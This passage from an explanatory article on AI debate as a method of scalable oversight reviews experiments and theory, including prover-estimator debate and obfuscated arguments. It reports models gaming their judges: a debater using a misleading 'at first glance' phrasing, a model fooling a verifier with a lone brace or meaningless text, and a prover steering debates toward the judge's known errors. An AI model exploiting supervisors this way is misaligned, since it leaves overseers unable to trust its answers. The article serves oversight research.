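Confidences of 80% and 60% give a target of 80%, while 62% and 60% give only 53%, so the model learns little from a small difference that may be noise. The consultant trained in nearly the same way, but without an opponent. The researchers needed the correct answers only to measure the judge's accuracy, not to compute either reward.

Over training, the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from the final stage rose from 31% to 67%, and the rate at which the consultant convinced the judge rose from 36% to about half. On 433 test questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only learned to imitate (p < 10⁻⁶). The judge's accuracy with consultants showed no clear trend.

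The 4-point gain is small, but its direction matters because training in the chess game made the prover more convincing and its speeches less informative. Here the judge became more accurate as the debater became more convincing, even though nobody had rewarded the debater for helping the judge.

Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with three kinds of consultancy to find out where debate's advantage comes from. The figures below are averages over versions of the models from different points in training.

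| Method | What the judge reads | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One consultant, defending the right answer half of the time | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A consultant for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | The same two consultants, side by side | 75% |
| Debate | Two advocates who can answer each other | 77% |

Most of the 9-point difference between the first and last rows appears before the advocates reply to each other. Hearing a case for each answer adds 4 points, and reading the two cases together adds another 3. Only the last 2 points could come from refutation, and even those may not, because judges were just as accurate after single-turn debates, in which the advocates could not reply.

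A single-turn debate and a single-turn double consultancy look identical to the judge, which reads one speech for each answer in both. They differ only in how the speakers trained. The judge was equally accurate with both at first, but in the second half of training it was more accurate with every version of the debater than with any version of the consultant. These differences were significant except in comparisons with the final consultant. Training against an opponent can therefore improve a speaker's arguments even if the opponent never replies to them.

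Differences in the speeches may explain this. The fully trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than it had at the start of training. The consultant quoted 70% fewer, though this figure is noisy, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech was repeated from its first. Repetition and unsupported assertion work equally well for true and false answers. A consultant can succeed with them because the judge has no better argument to compare them with, but a debater that relies on them loses to one that quotes the story.

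The debater's methods also worked on a judge it had not trained with. Versions of the debater that beat the others before the training judge also tended to beat them before an unmodified GPT-4o, with a correlation of 0.98. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned the weaknesses of the training judge. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, one of the researchers stressed that much remains to be done, because the experiments make the supervisor more accurate, while the aim is to make the trained model itself give more accurate answers.

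### Arguing for what one believes

In all of these experiments except the free-choice versions, one advocate had to argue for the false answer. That advocate may argue badly because the answer is false, or because it doesn't believe the answer. These explanations predict different results for a model that sincerely believes a false answer.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tried to isolate how a model's beliefs affect its persuasiveness. The researchers collected 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked four models each question five times and treated the most common answer as the model's belief. They discarded questions where rewording changed any model's answer, which left 145. Every pair of models then debated both sides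 of each question, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

All four models won more often when they defended what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But when another model, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments without knowing which side their author believed, it rated arguments against the author's own belief as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also cited more evidence and attacked the other side more.

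The judge's own opinions could explain both findings. In simultaneous debates, it chose the same side of a question in about 84.5% of its verdicts, whichever models were arguing. Models trained in similar ways may well have similar moral views. If the advocates and the judge mostly agree, an advocate arguing for its own belief is usually defending a view the judge already holds, and could win with a worse argument. These questions have no known answers, so the experiment can't show whether an advocate's belief in its side helps or harms a judge's accuracy.

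If advocates do argue less well for answers they disbelieve, experiments that assign sides probably make debate look more effective than it is. Kenton and colleagues raise a related concern that their models had all been trained to be honest, which may have handicapped those defending a wrong answer. Further training could remove the handicap, since a model that practices both sides gets the same reward for winning with a false answer as with a true one. When a model believes a false answer, the handicap instead affects the advocate for the true one.

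Arnesen and colleagues have some evidence about this last case. Before training their debater to win, they asked it which answer it would rather defend, and it picked the wrong one for 34% of the questions. On those questions, the judge was right 65.7% of the time after a debate and 56.7% after a single consultancy. Accuracy was lower than on the other questions (82.5% and 73.5%), but the judge still chose the true answer more often than not. A preference about what to defend is only a rough sign of belief, and these questions may also be harder for other reasons.

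Advocates who can choose their own sides, as in the original proposal, may not choose what they believe. When Carro and colleagues described a judge whose views conflicted with a model's own, the model often switched to the judge's side, which models rarely did without the description. If both advocates expect the judge to favor a false answer, they may both defend it, and then neither has a reason to refute it.

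### When an opponent doesn't help

A made-up extension of the chess game shows what an opponent needs to contribute. As before, 60% of the moves are legal, the prover defends every move with the same confidence, and the judge is right 60% of the time if it accepts them all. Now an opponent objects to every move, because it is rewarded for objecting. The judge tests each objection as well as it can and rejects the move if it can't refute the objection.

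| Situation | Objections that survive when the move is illegal | Objections that survive when the move is legal | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong opponent and a judge that can check | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Weak opponent and a judge that can check | 20% | 10% | 62% |
| Opponent that never addresses the claim | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Judge that cannot tell good objections from bad | 80% | 80% | 44% |

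In the first row, the prover's speech is still uninformative by itself, but the exchange is informative because an objection survives nine times as often against an illegal move. The prover now wins 90% of the time with a legal move and 10% with an illegal one, so if it could choose its claims, it would learn to choose true ones. In the last row, the judge would do better to ignore the opponent and accept every move, and the game would collapse again.

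Self-play is meant to prevent the mismatch in the second row by making the two advocates equally strong. But equal advocates may still both miss the same flaw, particularly if they are copies of one model. Irving and colleagues also describe a possible cycle during training in which both advocates become honest, forget how to expose lies for lack of practice, and then one starts lying again and beats the other. Keeping older versions of the model as opponents sometimes prevents this, but they know of no guarantee that it will.

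The third row resembles the result of the trained debates, where a second turn did not improve the judge's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues also found no significant effect when they cut debates from three turns to one. Arnesen and colleagues could not tell whether the advocates were not really answering each other or the judges gained nothing from their answers. If refutation should make debate work on harder questions, neither experiment has properly tested it yet.

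The problem in the last row is the most serious, because a stronger opponent doesn't fix it. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin that the judge never sees. If one advocate says heads and the other says tails, the debate can't help the judge decide, however skilled the advocates are. A judge may also see the evidence but be unable to follow the reasoning, or an advocate may hide a flaw in an argument too long for anyone to search.

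One of Arnesen and colleagues' debates between fully trained models shows that a denial can look much like a refutation. The models debated why a family in a story was traveling together. One advocate said the family were missionaries who wanted to colonize new planets, and quoted a character who looked forward to having many children there. The other said they hoped to make money, and quoted the grandfather talking about his hundred million dollars. In the second turn, each said the other's argument was "based on a misinterpretation" of the character's words. The program had confirmed that both quotations were in the story, but this check could not show the judge which advocate had misread them.

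## Training the judge together with the debaters

Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge once and left it unchanged while the advocates learned to win. The earlier *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes a setup in which the judge keeps learning from known answers while two copies of a debater learn from the judge. The chess game would work the same way if the skeptic found out after each ruling whether the move was legal, except that Anthropic's judge hears a case for each answer.

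The project followed an agenda that Samuel Bowman and Tamera Lanham had drafted. Irving and colleagues wanted rules for the debate, such as letting one exposed flaw decide it. Bowman and Lanham instead let the debaters learn what convinces the judge while the judge learned what leads it to the truth. Their judge could also leave a debate undecided. In a talk on the agenda, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (2023), Bowman described a judge who thinks one debater did a much better job but still puts the odds at 50-50, because that debater hasn't fully made its case. He was content to leave many debates unresolved if the judge was right about the rest.

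The judge in the language-model runs had no such option. Radhakrishnan left it out for simplicity, and thought including it would make winning harder for a dishonest debater but also for an honest one. The judge could still give the two answers nearly equal scores when it was uncertain.

### Speeches without replies

The questions came from QuALITY, a set of questions about stories that Arnesen and colleagues also used. Here too, only the debaters could read the story, and the judge chose between two answers. The team used 1,586 questions for training and kept 500 for testing. The questions are hard to answer by skimming. When five people had 45 seconds each to search the story, fewer than half found the right answer.

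Earlier attempts at Anthropic had failed because the models didn't engage with their opponents and weren't coherent enough for several rounds of argument. The team therefore asked each debater for a single speech, written without seeing the other side's. They hoped that good debaters would address the obvious objections in advance, but a debater can't expose a false claim it didn't expect.

As in the other experiments with stories, a program verified quotations for the judge, which partly made up for this. But the program treated a small copying error the same way as an invented quotation. One of the published debates concerns where a character named Dan took a visitor named Blote. The correct answer is a prison. The advocate for the wrong answer, a time machine factory, quoted Blote admiring the "bar-type construction" of the machines, and the program verified all of its quotations. The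 advocate for the prison quoted Dan's remark that this was where they "do time", but the program marked that passage as unverified. A judge that trusted only verified quotations, as instructed, would have ignored the best evidence for the correct answer, though the bars in the other advocate's quotation might still have suggested a prison.

### From a fixed judge to a learning one

Before doing any training, the team had the debater write several speeches for one side and kept the one that most raised the judge's confidence. A single placeholder sentence stood in for the other side. The debater reliably won more often when there were more speeches to choose from. This was mainly a check that training had something to improve.

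They then trained the debater by reinforcement learning. If s(A) and s(B) are the judge's raw scores for the two answers, the rewards are:

reward for arguing A = s(A) − s(B)

reward for arguing B = s(B) − s(A)

The difference is the logarithm of the odds the judge gives an answer. A debater that leaves the judge 75% confident in its side earns a reward of 1.10, and one that leaves the judge 95% confident earns 2.94. The other side loses the same amount. At first the team added a reward from a model that rates the general quality of a text, but the results were similar without it.

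Since the two rewards cancel out, the debater can't raise its total reward by making the judge ignore the arguments. Anil and colleagues' prover could gain this way, because an uninformed verifier gave it a lower average loss. In a debate, a judge that ignores the arguments helps whichever side has the worse evidence and hurts the other, so one side always has an incentive to keep the judge informed. Its success depends on whether the judge can tell its evidence from an imitation.

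In the first runs, the judge stayed fixed while the debater trained. When arguing for a wrong answer, the debater learned to open by conceding that the other answer might seem correct "at first glance" and then claiming that a closer look supported its own. The judge favored speeches with this phrasing, although it gave no evidence about the story.

The trick stopped being a problem when the team trained the judge alongside the debaters, using some of the debates to teach it to predict the correct answer from the question and the two speeches. Suppose the phrase appears in 80% of speeches for wrong answers and 20% of speeches for right ones. A fixed judge that favors the phrase would keep rewarding it, but a judge trained on the correct answers would learn that the phrase is four times as common in speeches for wrong answers and start to count it against the speaker. The debater would then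 do better to drop the phrase or use it equally on both sides, in which case it would give neither side an advantage.

A learning judge is supposed to discount the debater's style, but it risks discounting the evidence too. If the debater learned to invent equally good evidence for both answers, the judge would do best to ignore all of it and guess from the question alone, as the chess skeptic did.

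### What the judge gained

To measure how much the speeches contributed, the team trained a second, "blind" judge on the same questions and correct answers but without the speeches. The last column gives the difference between the two judges.

| Training steps | Judge with speeches | Blind judge | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% | 5.9 |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% | 8.7 |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% | 10.7 |

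The blind judge didn't improve on the test questions, so it had only memorized answers to the training questions. The judge that read the speeches must have learned something about them. By the end of training, it made about a third fewer errors than the blind judge. The blind judge's 67% accuracy is well above chance, perhaps because some wrong answers are implausible even to someone who hasn't read the story, or because the training data for Claude 2, the model behind all the players, included the stories from the web.

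The rise from 73.1% to 77.7% is about 23 more correct verdicts on 500 questions, and the update gives no margin of error. The judge's training produced the rise, since each figure in the table averages over the same collection of debaters, from weak to strong. The 4-point gain that Arnesen and colleagues later got came from improving the debaters. Radhakrishnan also compared one judge's accuracy across weaker and stronger debaters and found no strong trend. Radhakrishnan suspected that the models of the time weren't capable enough.

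The debaters became more persuasive. Bowman put their improvement at 100 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 64% of debates against the untrained version. Radhakrishnan read about 30 debates without knowing which version of the model had written them, and thought the later versions were better at finding the best evidence for their side. The judge's accuracy fell sharply when the debater arguing for the wrong answer was much stronger than its opponent, although it fell less for the judge from step 50 than for earlier ones.

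Radhakrishnan concluded that the protocol showed promise "in a simple and constrained setting" and named the shortage of tasks and data as the main obstacle. Bowman was somewhat more positive and said that the system got better at producing true answers even as the dishonest debater became more effective. The published averages don't quite confirm Bowman's claim, because they don't pair each judge with the debater from the same stage of training. They do suggest that collapse within these 50 steps is unlikely, since a judge that had begun to ignore the speeches would have moved toward the blind judge's 67%.

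### How long a judge can stay fixed

Later experiments on mathematics show that a model can learn to fool a fixed judge over a longer run. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a small verifier trained to recognize correct answers supplied the reward, and GPT-4o graded samples of the same answers as an independent check. After about 450 training steps, the verifier's scores and GPT-4o's diverged sharply. The model being trained had learned to get wrong answers accepted by writing a single character, such as an opening brace, or a long stretch of meaningless text.

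Updating the judge seems to help. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) reports that a fixed verifier made more and more errors as the model it judged improved, while a verifier trained alongside the model made fewer. The model also did better on all five test sets when its verifier kept learning. *Cooper* (2025) likewise found that updating the source of reward during training counters this kind of exploitation, though its method relied on an outside language model for the updates.

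None of these experiments included an opponent. In Arnesen and colleagues' project, the consultant seemed to learn a fixed judge's particular weaknesses, but the debater mostly didn't, so an opponent may protect a fixed judge for a while. Kenton and colleagues also kept their judge fixed when they trained debaters in 2026.

Joint training can fail if the players benefit from making the judge's work easy. *$V_1$* (2026), which trains one model both to write programs and to assess them, describes a loop in which the model writes empty programs because it can correctly assess them as wrong and collect the reward for good judgment. Anthropic's debater had no such incentive, since it earned nothing when the judge was right. A judge that learns only from its latest opponent may also lose its ability to handle older tricks, which is why Kirchner and colleagues kept solutions from earlier provers.

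A more basic limit is that the judge can keep learning only where someone can supply the correct answers. Nobody can do that for the questions researchers want to use debate on, so a judge trained this way eventually becomes a fixed judge. Radhakrishnan proposed a test of how reliable it would then be. Researchers would train the judge and debater together on several tasks, freeze the judge, and train a debater on a new task whose answers they know but don't reveal to the judge or the debater. The judge would pass if its verdicts on the new task became reliable as the debater improved. The project had too few tasks to try this.

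A listener at Bowman's talk asked whether debate would teach models to hide their errors in the judge's blind spots. Bowman thought that a careful judge who kept being fooled by the same fallacy would eventually learn to spot it. He said that "none of this works" if some weaknesses survive any amount of correction.

### Testing whether the judge uses the arguments

It can be hard to tell from accuracy alone whether a judge has learned to weigh evidence, ignores the speeches, or has a weakness that the debater has learned to exploit. Of the tests in the table below, the Anthropic project reported only the comparison of accuracy with and without speeches. The other tests, and what each kind of judge would do in them, are inferences from how the game works.

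| Test | Judge that weighs evidence | Judge that ignores speeches | Judge that the debater exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with a blind judge | More accurate | About as accurate | Often less accurate |
| Separate the cases by which side was true | Accurate on both sides | May favor one side | May favor one side |
| Delete the speeches | Verdicts change, mostly for the worse | Verdicts stay the same | Verdicts change, often for the better |
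| Replace the quotations with ones from another story, keeping the style | Accuracy falls | Verdicts stay the same | Verdicts mostly stay the same |

The second test detects a judge with a fixed preference, but it can't identify the cause. A chess skeptic that accepts every move is always right about legal moves and always wrong about illegal ones, whether it ignores the speeches or is persuaded by all of them. Deleting the speeches separates these two cases, because the verdicts will change only if the speeches were influencing them.

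Khan and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, which should make no difference, and found that language-model judges sometimes changed their verdicts. GPT-3.5-Turbo did this most often, and human judges rarely did. The models were usually less confident when the order mattered, so they may have relied on position when the arguments hadn't settled the question. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues showed their judges both orders and averaged the results, but this didn't solve the problem.

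Khan and colleagues also deleted parts of the speeches. Language-model judges did worse when they saw the debaters' prose without quotations, so they were evidently using the quotations as evidence. They did better with quotations alone than with both, because the prose helped whoever was defending the wrong answer.

Reading a judge's explanation can reveal whether it checked anything. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes debates about programs and grid puzzles in which the judge could see the whole problem and the proposed solution. A critic read the solution and either agreed or disagreed with it. Debate made the judge more accurate than consultancy did in three of the five pairs of models, and in those three the judge had done its own checking in at least 91% of the debates it decided correctly. In the other two, the critic was no better than the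 judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and its presence seemed to discourage the judge from checking. One judge, gpt-oss-20B, had checked in 82% of its correct verdicts when it heard only the solution's author, but in 31% when it also heard a critic.

One program in the study had to decide whether a tree with n points could have subtree sizes adding up to s. It rejected requests only when s was less than n, but the sum is always at least 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the supplied examples, found no problem and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge worked it out again, tried n = 3 and s = 3, found that the sum must be at least 5, and rejected the program.

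In another debate, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when n was 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, drew up a table of checks that credited the program with a special rule for that case, which it didn't have, and dismissed the objection with high confidence. A longer exchange might not have helped, since even in the three pairs where debate worked, removing the later speeches left the judge's verdict unchanged 94 to 99% of the time.

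Elasky and colleagues suggest using a small set of problems with known answers to check, before relying on a debate, whether the critic recognizes wrong solutions better than the judge does alone and whether the judge tests the critic's claims. Five pairs of models are too few to show that these checks predict success in general. Every pair that failed one check also failed the other, so the study can't show which weakness matters more.

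## Splitting an argument into parts, and a trained version that failed

In one of Elasky and colleagues' debates, the critic gave the judge a single fact to work out instead of a whole program to review. Recursive debate requires this narrowing. The prover splits its claim into subclaims that together support it, the opponent picks one it thinks is false, and the prover splits that one in turn. This continues until the disputed subclaim is small enough for the judge to check directly, and the judge never examines the rest of the argument.

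### A judge who checks one number

Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea with a dispute about how many prime numbers lie below some limit. There are six below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). If the prover claims seven, it must give counts for the lower and upper halves of the range that add up to seven. At least one of those counts is wrong, and the opponent points to it.

| Disputed range | Prover's count | True count | Prover's counts for the two halves | Half the opponent disputes |
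|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 | 4 and 3 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 | 1 and 2 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 15 |

The prover ends up claiming that 15 is prime, and the judge sees that it is 3 times 5. Apart from that check, the judge only has to add two numbers at each step. Doubling the range adds one more split, so a dispute about the first million numbers takes about 20 splits. If the prover had said six, it could have given correct counts at every step, and the opponent could not have won.

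Irving and colleagues prove a general version for a polynomial-time judge, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. With one advocate, such a judge can settle problems in NP by checking a short proof. With two advocates, the prover needs a first statement such that, whatever the opponent replies, the prover has a further statement, and so on until the judge accepts. If the number of statements may grow with the length of the question, debate with optimal play can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that limits a computer's memory but not its time. The proof takes only a few lines because a textbook theorem shows that every PSPACE problem has this nested form.

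Optimal play is a strong assumption because the opponent has to know which half contains the wrong count. For numbers hundreds of digits long, nobody could count the primes in either half. Irving and colleagues allow their advocates unlimited computing power and call the result an analogy. Real advocates would need shortcuts, and they would have to defend their conclusions in steps a person can follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that an argument a person can judge may be far too long for the AI to write out, even when the AI's own computation is short. Researchers therefore hoped that the advocates could use their shortcuts to find the right path through the long argument.

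### A flaw that nobody can find

Experiments at OpenAI weakened that hope. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates about physics problems in which people played both the advocates and the judges. The team fixed several problems. For example, when a dishonest debater changed the meaning of an ambiguous statement later in the debate, the team let the opponent question the dishonest debater's teammate, who had seen only the earlier part. But they found no fix for what they call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, although neither could say where.

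The simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows its factors. A dishonest prover can claim that it has no factors besides 1 and itself, and split this into two subclaims, that no such factors lie below some number X and that none lie above it. The opponent knows the original claim is false, but to say which subclaim is false, it would need to know something about where the factors are. If it could do this for every X, it could find the factors.

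The trick also works on other subjects. To defend a false claim F, the prover picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and argues for two subclaims, "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of them is false. If A is true, the second is false because F is false, and if A is false, the first is false. The prover then splits each subclaim in the same way. After ten levels there are 1,024 small claims and only one is false, so a judge who follows a random path to the bottom will miss it 1,023 times in 1,024.

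A judge could refuse to trust any large argument whose author can't rule out a hidden flaw, but honest arguments can be large too. Barnes and Christiano drew up partial arguments for correct answers to two of the physics problems, and each had around 30 steps with less than half the argument written out. At the steps the judge would have to check, the probabilities given by the honest and dishonest debaters differed by at most a few percentage points, such as nearly 100% against 96%. Small differences matter in a long argument because a conclusion that needs 30 independent steps is 74% likely if each step is 99% likely, but 29% likely if each is 96% likely. To favor the honest side, a judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident about a single step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

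They concluded that one can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. The evidence for how common the problem is is informal, and they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in their examples. They also doubted that the RSA-2048 argument would fool a careful judge, since the honest side could explain that a flaw in the proof of the primality test would be much easier to find than a factor. The physics arguments had no such obvious difference in difficulty.

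### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 to deal with this problem. The opponent becomes an estimator, which no longer has to locate the flaw. As *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* sets out, the game goes like this:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the correct answer is yes.
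2. The prover calls the estimator's latest probability too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how the truth of one depends on the truth of others.
4. The prover chooses a subclaim, and the players repeat steps 2 to 4 with it.
5. When the chosen subclaim is small enough, the prover again says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the judge checks the subclaim.

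The prover earns a small reward at the start to the extent that the estimator agrees with its answer. After that, it earns rewards by catching the estimator in an inconsistency. In each round, the average reward is

weight × direction × (new probability − old probability).

The old probability is the estimator's earlier probability for the current claim, and the new one follows from its probabilities for the subclaims. The direction is 1 if the prover said "too low", −1 if it said "too high" and 0 if it said "about right". In the last round, the judge's verdict (1 for true, 0 for false) replaces the new probability. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

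The weights depend on the argument's stability, ρ (rho), which limits how much errors can grow between the subclaims and the conclusion. If the estimator is off by at most 10 percentage points on every subclaim, the conclusion can be off by at most ρ times 10 points. Suppose a drug counts as effective if at least two of three trials are sound, and all three are. The estimator would have to judge two trials unsound at once to make the conclusion false, so errors of 10 points per trial can shift the conclusion by at most 15 points, and ρ is 1.5. If the conclusion needed all three trials, judging one unsound would be enough, the shift could reach 30 points, and ρ would be 3. The last round has a weight of 1, and each earlier round's weight is the next round's weight divided by ρ.

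In a short debate about the drug, the weights are 0.44 for the initial answer, 0.67 for the round where the prover names the three trials, and 1 for the judge's check of one trial. The prover honestly answers yes, says "too low" whenever the estimator doubts a true claim, and picks the trial the estimator doubts most. The table shows the prover's average score against three estimators.

| Estimator's probabilities | Initial answer | Consistency check | Judge's check | Total |
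|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for the drug and for each trial | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 40% for the drug, then 90% for each trial | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.66 |
| 40% for the drug, then 60% for each trial | 0.18 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.58 |

In the second row, the estimator starts with a lie and then moves close to the truth. If the trials are independent and each is 90% likely to be sound, the probability that at least two are sound is 97%. The prover had called the 40% too low, so it earns 0.67 times the difference of 0.57, or 0.38. In the third row, the estimator avoids any inconsistency by putting 40% on all three trials being sound and 20% on each pair being unsound. This gives every trial a 60% probability of being sound, and the judge's check then exposes the error. Both lies reduce the prover's initial reward, but the estimator loses more later because the later weights are larger.

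The estimator responds differently to an obfuscated argument. Suppose the prover claims that the product of two large primes is itself prime. It divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. The estimator gives the main claim a probability of 0% and each of the ten subclaims 90%, and adds that exactly one subclaim is false. These probabilities are consistent, so the prover gains nothing by comparing the main claim with the subclaims. If it picks one subclaim and says the 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, which averages to zero. Saying "too high" also gains nothing on average. In ordinary recursive debate, the opponent would have to guess which interval contains a factor and would lose nine times in ten.

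If the prover did know which interval contained the factor, it could pick that one, say "too high" and gain 0.9. The design therefore needs an estimator that can work out whatever the prover can. When a reader asked about this in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving replied that the two players are meant to be the same model or similar ones, and that a much stronger prover could make arguments its opponent can't handle.

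### What the guarantees need

Both guarantees use the reward an honest prover can secure, 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of rounds of splitting. In the drug example, d is 1 and the reward is 0.44. If the prover can answer every subclaim that may come up and its arguments have stability ρ, completeness guarantees it at least this reward on average, however powerful the estimator is. Soundness requires neither condition. It guarantees that, against any prover, some estimator can limit the average reward to the honest prover's reward times the share of questions the prover answers correctly, plus a small margin. A prover that is right 70% of the time would be limited to about 0.31 plus the margin, so it has a reason to become more accurate.

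This estimator needs only moderately more computation than the prover if each round has few subclaims. The computation needed rises steeply with the number of subclaims, because the estimator must give a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims, and ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves that such an estimator exists by starting from uniform guesses and correcting them whenever the prover could tell them from the truth. A limited number of corrections is enough, but nobody could run this procedure because every correction requires the true answers. The theorem therefore shows that a good estimator of moderate size exists, but not that training will find one.

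Whether the method is worth using depends on stability. Suppose an argument has three levels, with ten subclaims for each claim. If a conclusion needs all ten, ρ is 10, and a useful training signal takes on the order of 1,000 debates, no better than picking paths at random. If it needs more than half of ten sound pieces of evidence, ρ is 2, and the figure drops to about 8. Scientific conclusions that rest on many studies may have this form, but mathematical proofs usually don't, because one wrong step invalidates them. The paper suggests having a program check the mathematical parts in Lean, a language for formal proofs, and leaving the rest to debate.

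Barnes made this her main objection. Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, she praised the technical work but wrote that the protocol doesn't solve her original examples. She had wanted a way to tell long honest arguments from long dishonest ones, but this protocol defeats the dishonest ones by giving up on honest ones that are fragile in the same way. Irving agreed that the result shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of how serious a problem obfuscated arguments are. He added that later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem.

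A prover can sometimes make a fragile argument stable by supporting each claim with several independent pieces of evidence and taking a vote. But the protocol can't check that the evidence is independent. Ten news reports copied from one source would look like strong support, but if the source is wrong, all ten are wrong. Stability normally affects only whether true claims can pass, but if a prover gets stability by voting, evidence that only appears independent can also let false claims through.

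### Steering towards the judge's mistakes

The theorems also assume that the judge is right about the subclaim it finally checks. Even if the judge errs on only one subclaim in a hundred, the prover can exploit that error because it chooses which subclaim the judge sees. Suppose that in the drug example the judge wrongly rejects one of the sound trials. A prover that falsely answers no can steer the debate to that trial and say that the estimator's 100% is too high. It earns 1, more than twice the reward for honesty, so training would favor the lie. This is judge hacking, and splitting the claim gives the prover more subclaims on which the judge might make a mistake.

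If the estimator predicts the judge's mistake, it can protect itself by giving that trial a probability of 0 and the other two 100%. This still implies that the drug is effective, so the prover earns nothing. If the conclusion needed all three trials, this defense would fail, because a probability of 0 for one of them would contradict the estimator's confidence in the drug. The estimator could then avoid a loss only by matching the judge's mistake from the start. Charlie Steiner raised this problem in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, giving the example of a judge who finds any claim with a negative tone improbable. Irving accepted that systematic bias can break the scheme. He was particularly concerned about plans to use such methods to supervise automated safety research, because people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

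*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines what a developer would have to show to rely on a protocol like this. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The sketch uses prover-estimator debate, then unpublished, to support the claim that training rewards honest answers even when a prover could obfuscate. It keeps the stability requirement.

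The developer would also need what Buhl and colleagues call an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the model isn't passing up substantial reward. In the drug example, a prover that could earn 0.44 by being honest might never try the honest strategy during training, and the theorem about equilibria would then be of little use in predicting its behavior. Buhl and colleagues hope that ruling this out will be easier than detecting a model that hides its aims, because it concerns only how well the model collects reward. The sketch combines theory with evidence that experiments have not yet provided, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* warns that it still has many holes.

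### An attempt to train the players

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained separate copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters, as the prover and estimator. They used the QuALITY questions about long passages, and each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. Unlike the judges in earlier experiments with this dataset, the estimator could read the passage. Two much stronger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, served as the judge, with a majority vote over several checks.

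Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates per claim in each. After every iteration, the estimator trained to lower its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the judge's verdict of 1 or 0. After every fifth iteration, the prover trained by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. This schedule follows the theory, in which the estimator is updated several times per prover update so that the prover always faces an opponent that has adapted to it.

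Neither player clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score kept fluctuating. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, with occasional positive spikes. Its KL divergence, a measure of how far its outputs had moved from the original model's, stayed almost flat. When Guan and Hou tried versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters, the estimator's score still fluctuated heavily and the prover's reward stayed near zero. The largest model had trained for four days and 120 iterations.

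A sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model suggests one reason. The prover's first subclaim didn't represent the main claim, and its next one was barely related to the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level. A correct verdict on an irrelevant subclaim provides no information about the original answer, so a reward based on such verdicts gives the players little to learn from.

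Guan and Hou conclude that the players converged to "degenerate strategies" that exploit the estimator or carry no information. They attribute this to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and what training by small steps can learn. The debates were uninformative, but the flat KL divergence is poor evidence that the prover converged. With 100 iterations and an update every fifth, the prover had at most 20 updates and ended up close to where it started, so we can't tell from this run where the incentives would lead it.

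The measurements make the results harder to interpret. In the comparison run without training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability, and those debates appeared as a perfect Brier score of 0, which made the untrained estimator look better than it was. An accuracy of 60% is also hard to assess without knowing what share of the subclaims was true. If 60% were true, an estimator could reach that accuracy by calling all of them true. Guan and Hou describe two other comparisons, a model that answers directly and an ordinary recursive debate, but report no results for either. They also give no final accuracy on the QuALITY questions, so the experiment can't show whether prover-estimator debate did better or worse than a simpler method.

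Using language models as the judge adds another source of error. Guan and Hou found that the rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness. They partly blame incoherent subclaims, which are hard for any judge to rule on. They acknowledge that small models, shallow debates and the lack of direct training in splitting claims probably contributed to the failure, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that the failures are structural rather than artifacts of scale. They also built no test with deliberately hidden flaws, so the experiment didn't examine the problem the protocol was designed to solve.

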